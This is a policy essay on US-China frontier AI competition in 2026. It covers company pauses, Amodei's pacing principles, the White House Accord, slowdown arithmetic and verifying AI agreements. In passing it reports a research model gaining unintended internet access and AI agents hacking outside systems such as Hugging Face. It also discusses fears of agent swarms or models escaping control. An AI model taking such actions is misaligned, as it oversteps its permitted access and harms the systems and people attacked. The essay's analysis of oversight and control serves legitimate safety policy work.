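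Most countries are therefore unlikely to have their own frontier models soon, but they can influence how others use theirs. They can buy from both sides, run open-weight models on their own computers, and set conditions for any company that wants to sell to their people. The European Union does all three to some extent. Zhou Li notes that Europe is adopting Chinese open models partly to depend less on American suppliers, although 60 per cent of its AI chips still come from Nvidia.

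International bodies have less power than individual governments, but they have agreed on more than the US-China rivalry suggests. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) describes a Cambridge study of 1,041 policy documents from international bodies, including the UN, NATO, the G20 and the African Union. The study found the same priorities almost everywhere, including accountability for algorithms, data protection and help for workers, although the researchers had expected to find groups divided along American and Chinese lines.

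The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) wants people to know when AI affects a decision about them, while the African Union wants explanations that make sense locally. ASEAN has also signed AI statements with the United States and India and engaged with China's governance initiative, without taking sides.

This is good evidence that most governments do not see themselves as choosing between two orders. It is weaker evidence that they can restrain the two countries that matter most for frontier AI, since agreeing on a priority is much easier than enforcing it. *Qiushi* complains that negotiations over a single global standard often take years and that different forums duplicate one another's work. Trump has gone further and called international control of AI a "globalist scheme", according to CNA's *Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight* (2026).

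Chinese officials and scholars also describe two sides when it suits them. In *Beyond the AI race* (CISS, 2026), the Tsinghua University scholar Xiao Qian contrasts a vision of AI as a strategic asset, pursued through export controls and alliances, with one of AI as a public good for everyone. China's version of the second vision includes the new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai and 5,000 training places for people from developing countries. That would be about 40 places for each of some 130 countries, so the promise has more diplomatic than practical value.

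Some researchers want joint projects instead. Rendall and colleagues list proposals for an international agency to regulate superintelligence, and for a single international project with a monopoly on the most advanced research, like the American plans for atomic energy in 1946. The Soviet Union and the United States could not agree on those plans, and AI is harder to inspect than uranium. Rendall and colleagues think shared safety research might succeed even if the proposals fail.

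Companies make some of the most important choices on their own, including whether to publish a model's weights, how long to test it, which countries to serve and what to charge. Meta released an open-weight version of its strongest model in August 2026, while Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners. Both companies are American, so one could not predict from a US lead alone whether the leading model would be open-weight or restricted.

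### Seven outcomes

Ding suggested sketching several futures that are more likely than Anthropic's two. The table gives seven, which can overlap. A durable American lead, wide spread of AI, loss of control and capture by a few could all happen with the United States in front, so knowing who is ahead does not distinguish between them. Export controls most directly affect the first three rows and do little about the last two. Defences against misuse help in nearly every row, because they are useful whoever has the best model.

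| Outcome | Policies that make it more likely | Policies that limit the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Durable US lead | enforcing chip controls; keeping new methods secret; building power plants and data centres | legal limits on government use of AI; sharing benefits abroad; using the lead for safety work |
| Chinese lead | loosening chip controls without better American adoption; losing researchers and power supply | faster adoption; stronger cyber defences; alliances that do not depend on having the best model |
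| Parity without agreement | leaky controls; refusing talks; treating every safety rule as a concession | hotlines; agreed limits on sabotage; keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons |
| Parity with agreement | inspections of large data centres; shared safety research; credible promises not to exploit a lead | plans for cheating; lowering compute limits as algorithms improve |
| Wide spread | publishing weights; cheaper computing; building capacity in developing countries | screening orders for genetic material; repairing software early; testing models before their weights go public |
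| Loss of control | competition between developers; weak containment; automating research before anyone can check it | independent testing; pacing; better methods for controlling AI |
| Capture by a few | secret state or company projects; exemptions from courts and audits | elections and independent courts; protection for whistleblowers; limits on surveillance |

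## Slowdowns, pauses and talks in 2026

Two leading American AI companies held back their own models in 2026, and the head of one called for a law to slow the whole industry. The delays lasted days or weeks, short compared with a lead over China of four to eight months. The proposals went much further, and whether they make sense depends partly on what Chinese developers would do in the meantime.

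### What the companies held back

OpenAI paused some of its work twice, for less than a month in total. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, Axios reported. From 20 September to 1 October, it halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company now trains frontier models without a live internet connection, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

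Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if necessary.

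Anthropic also began experimenting with waiting periods. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make future models more capable. This slows the research very little, because researchers can use the previous model in the meantime. They lose a little over two days of work if the new model would have made them 20 per cent faster, and a week if it would have doubled their speed.

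The six-week delay is a bigger sacrifice for Anthropic. Amodei called it "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But that compares Anthropic with OpenAI and Google rather than China. Analysts measure the American lead from the best American model, so the lead hardly changes if Anthropic waits while its American rivals carry on. One company can therefore slow down without helping China much, but doing so also does little to slow the frontier.

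### Amodei's three steps and five principles

The autumn's debate began on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces his post, which had 172 million views. Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

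Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. The models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind because AI had been speeding up AI development since about the summer of 2026 and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

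He proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Banking regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in the same way. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Amodei says that some of this would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.
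3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

In November he turned the plan into five principles for legislation. The table is based on Stanton (2026), *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | an assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclosure of serious incidents |
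| Testing and auditing | mandatory tests by the government or licensed third parties, with a government power to block releases, training and internal use |
| Embedded evaluators | access for outsiders, roughly like an employee's, to safety practices and risk controls |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | for example, a waiting period before a much more capable model can help to build its successors |
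| Pacing | limits on how fast capabilities advance across the industry |

Amodei wants officials to follow a clear administrative process when they block models, so that they cannot make arbitrary decisions in secret. In June, a sudden order in a government letter led his company to shut down two models for nearly three weeks.

Pacing is the most ambitious of the five, because a regulator would have to measure how fast capabilities are advancing before it could limit them. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want to pace themselves. Euronews' *Who decides when AI should slow down?* (2026) reports that they now share data on how fast their models are improving, but disagree about how to measure it and when to slow down.

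A federal AI law is some way off. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and a spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, their Senate leader, has said AI will be a top priority. Stanton quotes Steven Cohen of Columbia University, who expects Trump to veto any regulation they pass and doubts that enough Republicans would vote to override the veto. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan is more hopeful because she thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of doing nothing. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

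### The White House Accord

Trump preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September he signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. "Super intelligence" is his new official name for AI in general. As Mascellino describes it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

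1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them.

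The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, but the Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves.

Amodei wrote in November that the Accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators, but the two are only loosely alike. An outside auditor can satisfy the Accord's third layer with occasional visits, while Amodei's evaluators would work inside the company and see training as it happened. None of the Accord's four layers limits how fast a company can develop its models, so a president who puts American leadership first could sign it without giving up any of the lead.

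The signatories disagreed about what they had signed. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. On the day of the ceremony, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The Accord's internal team and board committee would help in a case like that only if the executives listened to them.

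### How much time slowing down buys

Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead and slows to a fraction *r* of its normal speed, while the follower moves at a fraction *s* of the same speed. After *t* months, the leader has reached *L* + *rt* and the follower *st*, both measured in months of normal progress. They are level when

*t* = *L* / (*s* − *r*).

At full speed the leader would have gone *t*(1 − *r*) further by then. The slowdown has therefore delayed the leader's models, and gained time for safety work, by

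*L*(1 − *r*) / (*s* − *r*) months.

The table uses a lead of eight months, the top of the range for 2026.

| Leader's speed | Follower's speed | Months until parity | Months gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a pause) | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 16 | 8 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 32 | 8 |
| 0 (a pause) | 0.75 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 32 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | never | no limit |

If the follower keeps to full speed, *s* is 1, the two (1 − *r*) terms cancel, and the time gained equals the lead. With an eight-month lead, a total pause and a mild slowdown each gain eight months if continued to parity, but the pause reaches parity sooner. The leader can also stop before parity. Eight months at half speed would gain four months and leave a lead of four.

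If the follower is also slower than normal, a gentle slowdown gains more time than a pause, because the leader keeps moving while the follower slowly closes the gap. With the follower at three-quarters speed, a leader slowing to half speed gains 16 months, while a pause gains fewer than 11.

Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two. If the American lead is eight months and American companies work at half speed, Chinese progress would have to slow to 83 per cent of its normal speed to allow one extra year, and to 67 per cent to allow two. Export controls could cause some of that slowdown. On Greenblatt's formula, in which research speed depends on compute raised to the power 0.45, they would have to cut Chinese companies' research compute by about a third to gain one year and by about 60 per cent to gain two. Cuts of that size are possible in theory, but four years of controls have not visibly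 widened the American lead.

A slowdown could gain more time than the length of the lead, because the follower depends on the leader. Suppose a share *d* of Chinese progress comes from American work, through papers, distillation and products that show what is possible, and that this share slows down when American companies do. Then *s* = 1 − *d*(1 − *r*), and the time gained simplifies to *L*/(1 − *d*). If half of Chinese progress comes from American work, an eight-month lead gains 16 months, whatever speed the leader slows to. With the same lead, gaining Amodei's extra year takes a share of one-third, and gaining his second year takes two-thirds.

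Nobody knows what the share is. Chinese developers have stayed about the same distance behind for three years, which would happen whether they were copying or were just as fast on their own. The benefit would also arrive late, because followers would spend the first months catching up with advances the leader had already made. If Chinese companies kept full speed for the first eight months and then dropped to three-quarters, parity would come after 24 months instead of 32, and the time gained would be 12 months.

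Blocking leaks would work better than relying on the follower's dependence on the leader. A follower that could make only half of its progress alone, and could no longer borrow the rest, would never catch a leader moving at half speed. This is the best argument for Amodei's combination of domestic rules, chip controls, tighter security and a crackdown on distillation. But he was too optimistic when he wrote in September that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead, because that holds only if China slows at least as much as the United States.

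### Who should slow down, and on what conditions

On 30 November Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), he wrote on 6 December that American companies should pause only as part of a global move that included China. He called the chance of China joining "very low" but added that "we should try". Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, adds that the pause would have to be verifiable.

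The two statements are compatible, since a pause that included China would remove his fear of authoritarian states getting there first. Negotiating one also risks little, because diplomats can do so before any company stops work. He thinks a more realistic outcome is that democracies constrain China with export and security measures while Beijing limits its own developers because AI threatens the Communist Party's control. The article in the Party journal *Qiushi* about AI escaping human constraints, published three weeks earlier, makes such limits from Beijing a little more plausible. In the arithmetic above, the democracies' measures and Beijing's limits would both lower the follower's speed.

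Trump and his supporters think any slowdown is a gift to China. If China continues at full speed, they are right that a slowdown would shrink the US lead, by a month for each month of delay. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on what else the United States could do with the lead. If it could soon turn the lead into a lasting advantage, using the lead for safety work would mean giving up a lot. If followers catch up every six months anyway, the lead will never be worth much more than the time it provides. Aschenbrenner would also use part of a lead for a pause, but only in the middle of the takeoff. Amodei wants to start slowing down now because current models already show how alignment fails, but there is a case for saving the time until models are more dangerous.

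Others object to letting companies set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic is winning that competition and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that applied equally to all companies would tend to keep the leader in front. Anthropic's six-week delay is some evidence against the suspicion of self-interest, because it held back only Anthropic.

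Amodei himself says that nobody should rely on self-regulation, since one company's defection would be enough to put the public at risk. In June, OpenAI similarly argued in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that democratic processes, rather than any single laboratory, company or interest group, should set the pace of AI. The principle is sound, but it also gives a company a reason to carry on until Congress acts.

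The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the pacing itself is inadequate. Amodei's "race to the top" is the idea that a leading company can pull the others towards safer practices by example. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence to set that example, which encourages its rivals to race as well. Amodei partly concedes this, writing that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He also says that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. Mowshowitz argues that if Anthropic could have a good influence from second place, it has less need to be first.

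Mowshowitz is no softer on China than Amodei. He agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and he supports three bills on chip controls that Amodei wants in the annual defence legislation. So a person can want American companies to develop AI much more slowly and still want to keep chips from China. People who treat every safety rule as a concession to Beijing overlook this position.

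In *Alex Amadori's Shortform*, Alex Amadori of the campaign group ControlAI replied to an earlier essay by Amodei. He wrote that governments must restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide, and that restricting its deployment would not be enough, because a model can escape or seize power inside the company that built it before anyone releases it.

Someone who shared Coxon's fears might want American companies to stop even if China carried on. With an eight-month American lead, stopping would delay the most advanced AI by eight months if Chinese companies needed no American help, and by 16 months if half their progress depended on it. After that, the same danger would come from Chinese laboratories, over which the United States would have less influence. Stopping alone therefore makes sense mainly for people who think a system built in either country would probably escape control, or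 that an American halt would persuade Beijing to follow. *Qiushi*'s article is a reason to think Beijing might listen, but it contains no promise to stop.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

President Xi's state visit in late September led to a dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the channel in a footnote to his November essay. Although Trump had publicly refused to work with Beijing on AI, talks continued in November, and the two governments reached an understanding in Shenzhen that humans would stay involved in military decisions.

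Trump's refusal is largely compatible with the talks, because he objected to sharing the technology, and a report of an accident reveals little of it. A government that wants to stay ahead still needs to know whether a swarm of foreign AI agents attacking its hospitals is an act of war or a test that went wrong. OpenAI took five days to confirm its part in the Hugging Face attack. In a similar attack between the United States and China, five days would be a long time for two nuclear powers to be unsure of each other's intentions.

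But each government can use the channel to share only what it knows. The Accord does not legally require American companies to report incidents to Washington, whereas Amodei's first principle would require them to disclose serious ones. Chinese companies publish less about their failures than American ones do, and the Chinese government may or may not know more about those failures than the public does.

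In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding covers military decisions in general, but it is weaker because people need only be involved. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets drawn up by an AI system counts as involved. Neither government could check from outside how long the other's officers took, so the understanding works as a statement of what both sides regard as normal.

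Neither measure weakens either country's position in the race, which is probably why they came first. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before they first agreed to limit long-range missiles, by which time both had satellites that could count missile silos.

### What inspectors would have to check

Inspectors would find some kinds of AI agreement much harder to check than others.

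| Agreement | What inspectors need to know | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents | whether an incident happened | a government or company can keep quiet |
| Pausing large training runs | where the large data centres are and what they are computing | the size of run that matters keeps shrinking |
| Limiting the pace of progress | how capable the best models are, including unreleased ones | measurements are too rough to show cheating quickly |
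| Limiting self-improvement | which models a company uses in its own research | only somebody inside the company can see |

Large data centres are easy to find. A training run of 10^26 operations would take 32,000 H200 chips three months. The chips would need about 45 megawatts, counting 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the server and cooling. A site of that size shows up in satellite pictures and electricity records, but you cannot tell from the pictures whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Within two years, better algorithms could reduce the need to about 900 chips and a little over one megawatt. A company could put that many chips in an ordinary business building.

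Inspectors would also have to find undeclared chips. The Supermicro smuggling case alone probably involved enough chips to train a frontier model in secret. Export controls make this problem worse in one respect, because smuggled chips don't leave the records that legal sales do, and nobody could count them until Beijing admitted to having them.

A limit on the pace of AI development would be hard to verify. The top score on Epoch AI's index rises by about 14 points a year, so a country that promised to move at half speed but secretly kept to full speed would be about seven points above its promised level after a year. That is only slightly more than the range of uncertainty around one model's score, which was about six points for DeepSeek-V3.2. Outsiders would need about a year to be reasonably sure of cheating, and by then the country would be six months ahead of where it had promised to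 be. If it also kept its best model to its own staff, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview for six weeks, the index would not reveal the cheating.

Amodei's embedded evaluators deal with several of these problems, since people inside a company can see unreleased models, training jobs and which model the researchers are using. He calls them the key step towards verifying any commitment on pace. Arms control has a precedent in the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, under which American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory for years and Soviet inspectors watched an American one in Utah.

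Those inspectors counted missiles as they left and learned little about how to build one. An evaluator who can confirm that a company is keeping to its limits can also see its methods, which a rival could use within months. American companies that complain about distillation are unlikely to welcome evaluators chosen by Beijing, and Chinese companies would have the same worry about American evaluators. The two governments would need a body that both trusted, or equipment that showed what a data centre was doing without revealing how. A pause would be easier to check than a slowdown, because inspectors would only have to confirm that no large training run was under way.

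Existing arrangements cover a small part of this. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, six American companies have promised outside audits, and OpenAI and Anthropic compare data with each other. Washington has records of licensed chip sales, and the two governments have their incident channel. None of this lets Beijing see inside an American laboratory or Washington see inside a Chinese one. Open-weight releases come closest, since they let anyone test a finished model, but a tester cannot tell from the weights how fast the company is working on the next one.
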